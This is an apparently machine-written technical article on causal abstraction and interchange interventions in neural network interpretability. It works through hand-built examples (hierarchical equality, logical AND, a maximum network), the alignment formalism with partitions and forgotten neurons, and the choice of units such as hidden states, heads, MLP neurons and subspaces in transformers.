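# Units of analysis and partial interventions in causal abstraction of neural networks

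## Causal models of networks and the interchange intervention

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple algorithm describes what happens inside a neural network. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into procedures a person can follow. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, picks the parts of the network that might hold its intermediate results, and runs the network on one input while overwriting those parts with the values they take on a different input. The researcher then compares the network's output with the output the algorithm predicts. A match is evidence for the algorithm, while a mismatch means that either the algorithm is wrong or the researcher picked the wrong parts.

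Such a test is needed even though anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight in it and every number it computes. A complete record of millions of multiplications explains very little to a human reader, and many different procedures could produce the same outputs.

### Neurons, layers and hidden states

A neuron in an artificial network is a number. The network computes it by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding up the products (usually with a constant, the bias), and passing the sum through a simple function. One common function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer is a group of neurons that the network computes together from the layer before. The vector of numbers in a layer is called a hidden state if the layer is neither the input nor the output.

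Most current language models are transformers, and there the picture needs one refinement. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each token position, so a hidden state belongs to one layer and one position. Two kinds of component work on these vectors. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes as

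$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}) + \text{MLP}\big(x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l})\big)$$

where $x^{l}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$. (The attention term also depends on the vectors at other positions, which the notation leaves out.) Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At any layer it equals the vectors that first encoded the input plus everything the components have added so far, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it. One hidden state therefore mixes contributions from many sources, and replacing all of it replaces all of them together.

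### Networks and algorithms as causal models

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires describing both in the same terms. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses deterministic causal models for this. Such a model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that sets its value from the values of the others. The model is deterministic because the input fixes the values of all the other variables. The paper's smallest example has two variables, a digit X and a truth value Y, with Y True whenever X is greater than 5. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. For example, an intervention that sets Y to True makes Y True even when X is 0, but does not change X, because X does not depend on Y.

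A network fits this definition. Each neuron is a variable whose possible values are the real numbers, and its mechanism is the weighted sum followed by ReLU. An algorithm also fits, with each stored value as a variable and the line of code that computes it as the mechanism. The network is the low-level model and the algorithm is the high-level model. Researchers can measure and set a network's variables exactly, as Geiger and colleagues point out, whereas nobody can do so at will for the small-scale variables in causal models of weather, brains or economies.

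The running example from here on is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False otherwise. With pentagons, squares and triangles as the objects, (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) is True and (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) is False. The obvious algorithm has four input variables, X1 to X4, two intermediate variables and an output:

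- Y1 is True if X1 = X2 (the first pair is equal).
- Y2 is True if X3 = X4 (the second pair is equal).
- Z, the answer, is True if Y1 = Y2.

A lookup table with 81 entries, one for each possible input, would give the same answers without computing Y1 or Y2, so checking the answers, even on every input, could not distinguish the table from the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues chose the network's weights by hand so that it implements the algorithm. Two numbers encode each shape: the pentagon is (0.012, −0.301), the square (−0.812, 0.456) and the triangle (0.682, 0.333). The input is thus eight numbers, followed by two hidden layers of eight neurons each. The weights below come from the companion notebook, Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*.

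In the first hidden layer, neurons 1 to 4 compare the objects of the first pair. If those objects have codes $a$ and $b$, the four neurons hold the positive parts of $a-b$ and of $b-a$, so an equal pair gives four zeros and an unequal pair gives at least one positive number. The four values add up to a distance $d_1$ between the two objects. Neurons 5 to 8 do the same for the second pair and add up to $d_2$. The rest of the network turns the two distances into a score for each answer:

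$$\text{score}_{\text{False}} = |d_1 - d_2| - 0.999999\,(d_1 + d_2), \qquad \text{score}_{\text{True}} = 10^{-14}$$

The network outputs the label with the higher score. If exactly one pair is unequal, the False score is a millionth of that pair's distance, which is still far above True's constant score of $10^{-14}$, so the network outputs False. If both pairs are equal, the False score is exactly zero, and if both are unequal, it is well below zero, so the network outputs True in either case.

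So a natural guess is that neurons 1 to 4 of the first hidden layer represent the algorithm's variable Y1 and neurons 5 to 8 represent Y2. Such an assignment is called an alignment, and a part of the network that a researcher treats as one variable, such as neurons 5 to 8, is called a unit.

### One swap, worked in full

The test needs a base input, on which the network runs, and a source input, which supplies the replacement values. Let the base be (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source be (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle).

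In the algorithm, Y1 is True and Y2 is False on the base, so the answer is False. On the source, Y1 is False and Y2 is True, so the answer is again False. If we run the algorithm on the base but give Y2 the value it has on the source, Y1 is still True, Y2 becomes True, and the answer changes from False to True.

In the network, the matching operation is to run the base and overwrite neurons 5 to 8 with the values they take on the source:

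| Run | Neurons 1–4 | Neurons 5–8 | False score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.494, 0, 0, 0.123 | 0.0000016 | False |
| Source | 0, 0.757, 0.824, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0000016 | False |
| Base, with neurons 5–8 from the source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | True |

The network's output changes from False to True, as the algorithm predicted. Neither original run produced True, so the swap cannot have worked by copying the source's answer. The new answer combines information about the base's first pair with information about the source's second pair.

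The network and the algorithm also agree when we take Y1 from the source. Neurons 1 to 4 become (0, 0.757, 0.824, 0), the distances are 1.581 and 1.617, the False score drops to about −3.16, and the network outputs True. In the algorithm, Y1 and Y2 are now both False, so it also outputs True.

Running the base with a unit set to the value it takes on the source is called an interchange intervention, or swap for short. Much of the literature on language models calls it activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which the model continues with "Rome", and "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris". If running the Colosseum prompt with one hidden state from the Eiffel Tower prompt shifts the output towards "Paris", this suggests that the hidden state carries what distinguishes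 the two prompts. Although the operation is the same under both names, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) observes that people who patch activations often do so without a complete high-level model, so they have no algorithm for determining what the output should be.

One matching swap is weak evidence because a two-way answer is right by chance half the time. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source for each intermediate variable, plus 531,441 combinations in which Y1 and Y2 come from two different sources. Geiger and colleagues supply code to verify that the hand-built network matches the algorithm in every case. The Geiger notebook repeats the test with twenty objects instead of three on a sample of 2,048 swaps, all of which match.

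### Scoring a network that matches only some of the time

Trained networks are messier, and they were the target from the start. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, introduced the interchange intervention to study BERT, an early transformer. They had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. Their algorithm stores one intermediate value, the relation between the two words (*dance* entails *move*), and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". They chose one location in BERT's third layer as the most promising of 36 and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples. BERT did not match the algorithm across the board. It did match on every pair within each of four subsets of the examples, which had 98,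 63, 47 and 37 members. Had the swaps affected the output at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 members would have been below $10^{-8}$. So the match was real, though the four subsets together held at most about 9% of the examples. (Their search was a quick, greedy one and might have missed larger subsets.)

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, then tied the procedure to an existing mathematical theory of when one causal model is a simplification of another. They still reported the size of the largest subset with perfect agreement. The measure now in general use came next, from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction:

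$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{Y \leftarrow s}(b) = L_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

$D$ is a set of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$. $H_{Y \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer on the base when its variable $Y$ is set to the value it takes on the source, and $L_{U \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer on the base when the aligned unit $U$ is set to its value on the source. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

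In the original definition, $D$ contains every possible pair of inputs, so an IIA of 1 means that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for that variable. Real tasks have too many inputs to test every pair, so researchers test a sample. A high score on a sample supports the alignment on the tested pairs, but *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to search for alignments, states that such a score does not by itself establish an abstraction.

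Low scores also need care, because a unit with no effect can score well above zero. Suppose a network answers every hierarchical-equality input correctly, and someone aligns Y2 with a neuron that has no effect. Swapping that neuron never changes the output, so the network matches the algorithm whenever base and source agree on Y2. If the three shapes are equally likely, Y2 is True a third of the time, and the two inputs agree in 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9 of pairs, giving the neuron a score of 56%. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues had already singled out the swaps that change the algorithm's answer, which they call impactful, because only those show that a unit has an effect.

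### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

The 2022 paper also contains a network small enough to check by hand that gets every answer right and still fails the test. The task is logical AND: output True if both inputs are True. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, V1 and V2, one for each input. With True coded as 1 and False as 0, the network has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

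It outputs True if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 on (True, True) and 0.5, 0.55 and 0 on the other three inputs, so all four answers are correct.

Suppose we align $h_1$ with V1 and $h_2$ with V2, then run the base input (False, True) with V1 taken from the source input (True, False). In the algorithm, V1 becomes True and V2 is still True, so the output should be True. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.45 and $h_2$ stays at 0.5. Their sum is 0.95, and the network outputs False.

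The two small weights of 0.05 cause the failures. Each neuron holds mostly one input plus a trace of the other, and the network clears its threshold on (True, True) only because both traces are there. A swap can remove a trace, and 6 of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs for each of the two variables) fail for this reason. The IIA is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%, compared with the 75% that two neurons with no effect would score on this task. On the eight swaps that change the algorithm's answer, the network matches the algorithm four times.

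Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on a failed swap. The main weights rose from 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, the other parameters shifted a little, and IIA rose to 100%. The original and updated networks give the same answers on all four inputs, but under this alignment the AND algorithm is a causal abstraction of only the updated one.

The same thing happens in trained networks. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) audits 50 networks on a simplified image task in which one part of the input points to another. It reports that a network's observed behaviour was not enough to determine which algorithm the network had implemented. For some of these networks, the algorithm that the task's design suggests gave the wrong prediction for 52% of the interventions that changed at most two internal variables.

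Only the swap puts the AND network in the state $h_1 = 0.45$, $h_2 = 0.5$; no input does. One could argue that the network handles every state that an input can produce, and that the test faults it for an artificial one. The strength of this argument depends on what the rest of the state is doing during a swap, which is one of two questions that determine what an IIA figure means.

The other question is which parts of a network count as units. In the hand-built network the answer was known, because its designers had put Y2 in neurons 5 to 8. Nobody makes that choice in a trained network, and *Specialist Mediators* (2026) lists attention heads, MLP blocks, channels, neurons and learned features as candidates. Directions that span many neurons are another candidate. In 2020 Geiger and colleagues suspected that the whole vectors they swapped in BERT were too coarse a unit. A Stanford AI Lab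 post by the method's developers describes the set of alignments one could test as astronomically large.

Swapping the whole state avoids the choice of units but gives up most of the information. Replacing all eight neurons in the hierarchical-equality example makes the network output False, the source's answer, but this would happen whatever the neurons represented, since nothing of the base is left downstream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves more generally that replacing every state through which the input can affect the output reproduces the source run exactly. To test Y2 separately from Y1, a researcher has to leave part of the state at its base values. The network then runs on a mixture of two inputs and can behave differently than it does on either one. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that in one of seven models on a sentiment task, replacing the hidden states at only the adjective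 and verb positions moved the output about 20% further than switching entirely to the source input. The second question is what such a partial swap shows about the part that was replaced.

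## Grouping neurons into variables, and the neurons left out

In the hand-built equality network, neurons 1 to 4 of the first hidden layer represent Y1 and neurons 5 to 8 represent Y2. The eight neurons of the second hidden layer represent no variable in the algorithm, although the network needs them to solve the task. Geiger and colleagues' formal definition of an alignment allows for such neurons and determines which interventions on a network count as interventions on the algorithm.

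An alignment consists of a partition and a set of maps. The partition, written $\Pi$, divides the network's neurons into cells that do not overlap. Each high-level variable $X$ gets a non-empty cell $\Pi_X$, and one further cell, $\Pi_\bot$, collects the neurons that correspond to no high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues call these neurons forgotten. Each high-level variable also gets a map:

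$$\pi_X:\ \text{values of the neurons in } \Pi_X \;\longrightarrow\; \text{values of } X$$

The map may leave some settings of the neurons without a high-level value, but every value of $X$ must correspond to at least one setting. The equality network has this alignment:

| High-level variable | Cell | Map |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3, X4 | Input neurons 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | A shape's two-number code gives the shape |
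| Y1 | Neurons 1–4 of the first hidden layer | Four zeros give True; the values for an unequal pair give False |
| Y2 | Neurons 5–8 of the first hidden layer | As for Y1 |
| Z | The two output scores | True if the True score is higher, otherwise False |
| None (forgotten) | All eight neurons of the second hidden layer | No map |

The four neurons in Y1's cell hold the positive parts of the differences between the two objects' codes. Three shapes make nine ordered pairs. The three equal pairs all give (0, 0, 0, 0), and each of the six unequal pairs gives a different vector, such as (0.670, 0.634, 0, 0) for triangle and pentagon. So the map assigns Y1 a value at only seven points in the four-dimensional space of neuron settings, True at one and False at six.

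In the second hidden layer, two neurons hold the positive parts of $d_1 - d_2$ and $d_2 - d_1$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances between the objects in each pair. Two more hold $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the last four are always zero. The alignment omits these quantities only in the sense that the algorithm has no variable for any of them.

The ban on overlapping cells matters because researchers want to set one variable without setting another. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of a 100-by-100 pixel grid in which one high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so nobody can set the upper count to 5,000 and the left count to 0. But the ban also lets each low-level variable belong to only one high-level variable, while single neurons often contribute to several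 concepts, as Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. That is one reason to look for variables among rotated directions instead of neurons.

### Setting part of a cell

Geiger and colleagues translate an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm only if it sets every neuron in one or more cells, not counting the forgotten cell. The map for Y2 takes all four numbers as input, so if an intervention fixes only two of them, the value of Y2 still depends on the other two.

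Suppose the base is (pentagon, pentagon, pentagon, triangle) and the source is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, pentagon). The second pair is unequal in both, so Y2 is False in both. A researcher then swaps only half of the cell:

| Run | Neurons 5–6 | Neurons 7–8 | Value of Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0.670, 0.634 | False |
| Source | 0.670, 0.634 | 0, 0 | False |
| Base, with neurons 7–8 from the source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | True |
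| Base, with neurons 5–6 from the source | 0.670, 0.634 | 0.670, 0.634 | None |

Replacing neurons 7 and 8 leaves four zeros, the pattern for an equal pair, and changes the network's output from False to True. In the algorithm, swapping Y2 between these inputs cannot change the output, because Y2 is False on both. Replacing neurons 5 and 6 instead gives a pattern that no pair of objects produces. Setting half of Y2 to its source value therefore has no meaning in the algorithm, even though the network can carry out the operation.

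Removing neurons from the cell does not help. If neurons 7 and 8 alone represented Y2, with 5 and 6 left out, then (0, 0) would have to represent both True, for every equal pair, and False, for the pair of triangle and pentagon. As Geiger and colleagues note, the abstraction does not hold for an alignment if two inputs produce the same cell values but different high-level values.

Beckers and Halpern describe the same difficulty using an example about voters. Their low-level model has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and their high-level model stores only the total number of yes votes in each group. Under their rule for translating interventions, a low-level intervention matches a high-level one if both leave exactly the same high-level states possible. Making one voter vote yes leaves that group's total anywhere from 1 to 33, so it doesn't match any intervention that sets the total.

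This rule is sometimes more permissive than the full-cell rule. If the high-level variable recorded only whether anyone in the group voted yes, fixing one vote to yes would determine its value, so the intervention would translate.

The rule is much stricter for forgotten neurons, however. Setting one of them leaves every high-level state possible, just as doing nothing does, so the rule translates it as doing nothing. The abstraction then fails if the intervention changes anything that the high-level model describes. In the equality network, setting the first neuron of the second hidden layer to 5 on an input with two equal pairs raises the False score from 0 to 5 and flips the answer. The second layer therefore cannot be forgotten under this rule. Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by giving interventions on forgotten neurons no translation, but their definition then does not constrain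 the effects of setting those neurons directly.

Even a full cell can be a bad variable, and total cholesterol is an example. It combines LDL, which in the usual simplified picture raises the risk of heart disease, with HDL, which lowers it. If LDL is 130, HDL is 50, and risk is LDL minus HDL (a formula invented for this example), then the total is 180 and the risk is 80. Raising either LDL or HDL by 30 brings the total to 210, but the risk rises to 110 if LDL was raised and falls to 50 if HDL was raised.

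Specifying both LDL and HDL makes the low-level intervention complete, but the high-level model still fails. The interventions (LDL, HDL) = (160, 50) and (130, 80) both translate to "total = 210" but have different effects on risk, so no rule for computing risk from the total can give the correct result for both. Beckers and Halpern state the general condition using a sum of three variables, which is a poor high-level variable if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

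The cell for Y1 meets this condition. Its six False patterns correspond to distances between 1.304 and 1.617, and the network gives the same answer whichever pattern is present, so the differences between them can safely be ignored for these shapes.

### From a network to an algorithm in three operations

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment is equivalent to three operations performed in order. Marginalisation removes the forgotten neurons and connects their direct causes to their direct effects. Variable merge then turns each remaining cell into a single variable, whose value is the full list of its neurons' values. Finally, value merge applies the maps, so that several lists become the same high-level value.

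The equality network starts with 26 neurons: eight inputs, two hidden layers of eight and two outputs. Marginalisation removes the second hidden layer and leaves 18. The output scores now depend directly on the first hidden layer, through $d_1$ and $d_2$. Variable merge reduces the 18 neurons to seven variables: four inputs, Y1, Y2 and Z. Y1 still has seven possible values, each a list of four numbers, and value merge reduces them to True and False.

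Marginalisation by itself loses no predictions about the neurons that remain, because it only substitutes one formula into another. After variable merge, the neurons in a cell can no longer be set separately. Value merge is riskier because it is valid only if differences within a group of values have no effect on anything the high-level model describes.

When that assertion is true, merging can improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck is misleading, because scarlet would have worked too. Likewise, saying that the pattern (0.670, 0.634, 0, 0) caused the equality network's answer includes too much detail, because any unequal pair would have had the same effect.

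Merging neurons can also create loops in the causal graph. If a neuron in layer 1 affects one in layer 2, which affects one in layer 3, then merging the first and third neurons produces a variable that both affects the second neuron and is affected by it. Geiger and colleagues allow such causal loops, and derive a high-level model that has them from a loop-free causal model of bubble sort, a simple sorting procedure.

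### A forgotten neuron that still carries information

To illustrate the operations, Geiger and colleagues use a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons and one output:

$$Y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$$

At most one of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ is positive, and their sum is the absolute difference between the inputs. $Y_3$ is the sum of the inputs. The output is half the total of all three, which equals the larger input. For (5, 3), this is ½(2 + 0 + 8) = 5.

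The first operation forgets $Y_3$. Its contribution does not vanish, so the formula for the output becomes

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$$

and the graph gains direct links from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the output. A researcher who forgot $Y_3$ but left out these links would have a chain in which the inputs affect $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and only those affect the output. The chain predicts that swapping both neurons always gives the source's answer. With (1, 3) as the source, the swap sets them to (0, 2), and the chain predicts an output of 3. The network outputs 5 if the base is (5, 3) and 11 if the base is (10, 10). The difference comes from $Y_3$, which still holds the sum of the base's inputs.

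The alignment also leaves out the second hidden layer of the equality network, but this does not cause the same problem. That layer is downstream of the cells, so the network recomputes it from the new values after a swap, whereas $Y_3$ is beside the swapped cell and keeps its base value. The definition of an alignment puts both kinds of neuron in $\Pi_\bot$. In a language model, a test that swaps a few dimensions of a hidden state leaves out all the others at that layer and position, and these keep their base values, as $Y_3$ does. Any information they carry is a hidden dependence on the base input unless the high-level model has a link for it.

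In the maximum example the link is there, so the first two operations are sound. The second merges $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers. The third replaces the pair with a variable $Y^*$ that records which input is larger: $Y^*$ is 1 if $x_1 \geq x_2$ and 0 otherwise. The resulting algorithm outputs $x_1$ when $Y^*$ is 1 and $x_2$ when it is 0. (The printed map tests whether $y_1 \geq 0$, which is true of every ReLU output. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, and testing whether $y_2 = 0$ would achieve it.)

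This algorithm gives the right answer for every input. A swap gives a different result:

| Run | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | $Y_3$ | Network's output | Merged algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 3) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Source (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Base, with $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ from the source | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The second number is larger in the source input, so $Y^*$ is 0. Inserting that value into the base run makes the algorithm output the base's second number, 3, but the network still outputs 5. The model before the value merge correctly predicts ½(0 + 2 + 5 + 3) = 5, so the value merge causes the error.

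Geiger and colleagues present the final model as a constructive abstraction of the network, which means it should match the network under every intervention that has a translation. Their definitions don't exclude this swap, since it sets a full cell and the map as printed covers every pair of real numbers. For tests based on swaps, they restrict the maps to values that some input produces, but (0, 2) meets that condition because the input (1, 3) produces it. Their discussion of the merge considers only cases in which $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ agree with the current inputs.

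Limiting the test to those cases would leave nothing to test. For a base $(b_1, b_2)$ and a source $(s_1, s_2)$, the network outputs $\tfrac{1}{2}(|s_1 - s_2| + b_1 + b_2)$ after the swap, while the algorithm outputs $b_1$ if $s_1 \geq s_2$ and $b_2$ otherwise. The two are equal only if $s_1 - s_2 = b_1 - b_2$, and then the source and base have the same values for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, so the swap changes nothing. If both inputs can be 1, 2 or 3, this happens in 19 of the 81 swaps, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 23%.

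The merged variable $Y^*$ records which neuron holds the gap but discards the gap's size. The network adds $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, so its output depends on the size of the gap, not on which neuron holds it. A merge that works is $D = y_1 + y_2$, which gives (2, 0) and (0, 2) the same value. The algorithm then finds the gap, adds it to the sum of the inputs, and halves the result, which matches the network on every swap. The error doesn't affect the general theory, but it shows how easily a natural description of a task ("work out which number is larger, then output it") can be mistaken for a description of the mechanism.

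### Which interventions each claim covers

"The algorithm is an abstraction of the network" can mean several things. The weakest formal version in common use is exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. It needs a list of allowed interventions on the low-level model, a map $\tau$ from low-level states to high-level states, and a map $\omega$ from low-level interventions to high-level ones. For a deterministic network $L$ and algorithm $H$, the condition is

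$$\tau(\text{state of } L \text{ under } i) = \text{state of } H \text{ under } \omega(i) \quad \text{for every allowed } i$$

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

If the list of allowed interventions is short enough, almost any two models can meet the definition of an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern take two unrelated models, fix the input of each, and allow only the empty intervention. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, because $\tau$ can send every state to the one state the other model reaches. The original definition includes a probability distribution over inputs, which lets the example put all the probability on one input. Beckers and Halpern rule the example out by defining a uniform transformation, which must match for every distribution over the low-level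 model's inputs.

That repair is not enough, as another of their examples shows. Two models each have variables $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ determines $X_2$ in one model, and the two variables are independent in the other. The dependent model allows only interventions that set $X_1$, and the independent model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Both kinds of intervention result in $X_1 = X_2$, so if $\omega$ pairs the interventions that produce the same values, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in only one of them.

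The trick depends on choosing $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. Beckers and Halpern therefore define abstraction so that $\tau$ determines the translation $\omega$, through their rule about which states remain possible. They also require every high-level state to be the image of some low-level state. The researcher can still choose which interventions are allowed. Strong abstraction removes this choice by requiring the match to hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation, and the translations to include every possible high-level intervention. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses the term "vanilla" causal abstraction for the case in which the high level allows every intervention of this kind.

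Constructive abstraction is strong abstraction with the neurons divided into cells. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without cells, the map can be so entangled that it gives little insight into the network. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. They conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, given a few technical conditions.

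Experiments on networks usually test a weaker notion, which Sutter and colleagues call the input-restricted version. In this version, an intervention may set a unit only to a value that the unit takes on some input, or that results from an earlier swap of the same kind. They describe this as the notion that practitioners typically use, in a form that also allows transformed variables in place of neurons.

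| Claim | Interventions it covers | Requires cells |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive abstraction | Every low-level intervention with a translation, reaching every high-level intervention | Yes |
| Strong abstraction | The same | No |
| Abstraction | A list the researcher chooses, with the translation fixed by the state map | No |
| Exact transformation | A list the researcher chooses, with a translation the researcher also chooses | No |
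| Input-restricted constructive abstraction | Full cells, set only to values that inputs or earlier swaps produce | Yes |

Each of the top four claims implies the ones below it, down to exact transformation. The input-restricted version follows from constructive abstraction and is a kind of exact transformation. Neither the input-restricted version nor strong abstraction implies the other in general, because the input-restricted version requires cells but covers fewer values.

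Papers use the term "constructive abstraction" for different claims. Beckers and Halpern require each cell's map to cover every possible setting of its neurons. Geiger and colleagues allow partial maps, and for swaps they leave each map undefined for settings that no input produces. Under their usage, the hand-built equality network is a textbook example of constructive abstraction.

Without the gaps, it fails however the maps are completed, even if we consider only the first hidden layer. Let the four numbers in the first cell add up to 1 and those in the second to $10^{-7}$. Either cell makes the network output False when the other is all zeros, so each would have to mean "unequal". The algorithm therefore predicts True when both cells have these values. But the network outputs False, because its False score is about $10^{-6} - 2 \times 10^{-7} = 8 \times 10^{-7}$, far above the True score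 of $10^{-14}$.

The failure can affect ordinary inputs, even though none of the three shapes produces a distance of $10^{-7}$. Suppose we add a fourth shape whose code differs from the pentagon's by that amount. For the input (fourth shape, pentagon, pentagon, triangle), both pairs are unequal, so the correct answer is True, but the network answers False. The perfect result on every swap among the three shapes applied to those shapes' values, not to the gaps in the maps.

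## Which parts of a network can serve as units

The definition of an alignment applies to any division of a network into cells and doesn't specify which division to try. With a trained language model, a researcher has to choose what kind of part to swap and then find the right part of that kind. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the kinds in use and compares them by how fine-grained they are, whether the relevant information has to pass through them, and whether they already exist in the network or have to be found with a second model.

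The counts in this table are for one token position in Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 36 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

| Unit | What a swap replaces | What keeps its base value | What the choice assumes | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | All 4,096 numbers after one layer | Hidden states at other positions | The variable is in one place at one stage | 36 |
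| Attention head | What one head adds to the hidden state | What all the other components add | One head carries the variable | 1,152 |
| MLP block | What one MLP adds | As above | One block computes the variable | 36 |
| Single MLP neuron | One number inside an MLP | All the other neurons | The variable has a neuron to itself | 442,368 |
| Set of dimensions | Chosen numbers in one hidden state | The other numbers in it | The variable lines up with the axes | $2^{4096}$ per layer |
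| Direction or subspace | The part of a hidden state along chosen directions | The part at right angles to them | The variable is linear, at any angle to the axes | Infinitely many |
| SAE feature | One coefficient in a learned sparse description of a hidden state | The other coefficients and the description's error | Concepts are directions, with few active at once | As many as the SAE has, often millions |
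| Role–filler pair | The vector for one item in one position, such as "cats" as subject | The vectors for the other pairs | A hidden state is a sum of such pairs | Roles times fillers |

### Hidden states, heads and MLP blocks

A whole hidden state is the easiest unit to search for. Qwen3-8B has 720 of them on a 20-token prompt, few enough to swap one at a time. A successful swap shows that the network holds some information its output depends on at that layer and position. But if the state after the word "Paris" carries both the city's country and its language, the swap replaces both, and the result does not show which one the output depends on.

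Using attention heads and MLP blocks as units divides the residual stream by which component wrote each contribution. Swapping a head means subtracting its output on the base input from the residual stream and adding its output on the source input. The contributions of earlier layers stay in place. If two heads carry the same information, swapping one leaves the other's copy at its base value, so the swap may have little effect even though the swapped head carries the variable.

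In a well-studied example, GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Four of its heads help by making the repeated name less likely. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to divide these heads between two variables, which name is repeated and where it appears. The best division assigned three heads to the position and one to the name. Whole heads were too coarse even in this example, since aligning each variable with directions inside the heads' outputs matched the high-level model more closely.

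### Neurons and their axes

The literature uses "neuron" in two senses, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the other. In *MIB* it means any single number in a hidden vector. Most recent work on interpreting neurons reserves it for the numbers inside an MLP block, just after the non-linear step. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, such a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Leaving out any constant term, the block's output is

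$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its fixed vector. Swapping neuron $i$ changes the block's output by $(a_i(\text{source}) - a_i(\text{base}))\,w_i$. Other neurons in the same block keep their base values, while later layers recompute theirs.

The non-linear step makes the axes of an MLP special. If two neurons hold (1, −1) before a ReLU, the ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the network's weights cannot be rotated freely at this point. Axes that the network's operations single out in this way are called a privileged basis.

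The residual stream has no such step, but its coordinates still stand out in practice. This is surprising because one could in theory rotate the stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, so there would be no reason to expect a concept to line up with one of its 4,096 coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a March 2023 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, provisionally attributes the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises each dimension separately.

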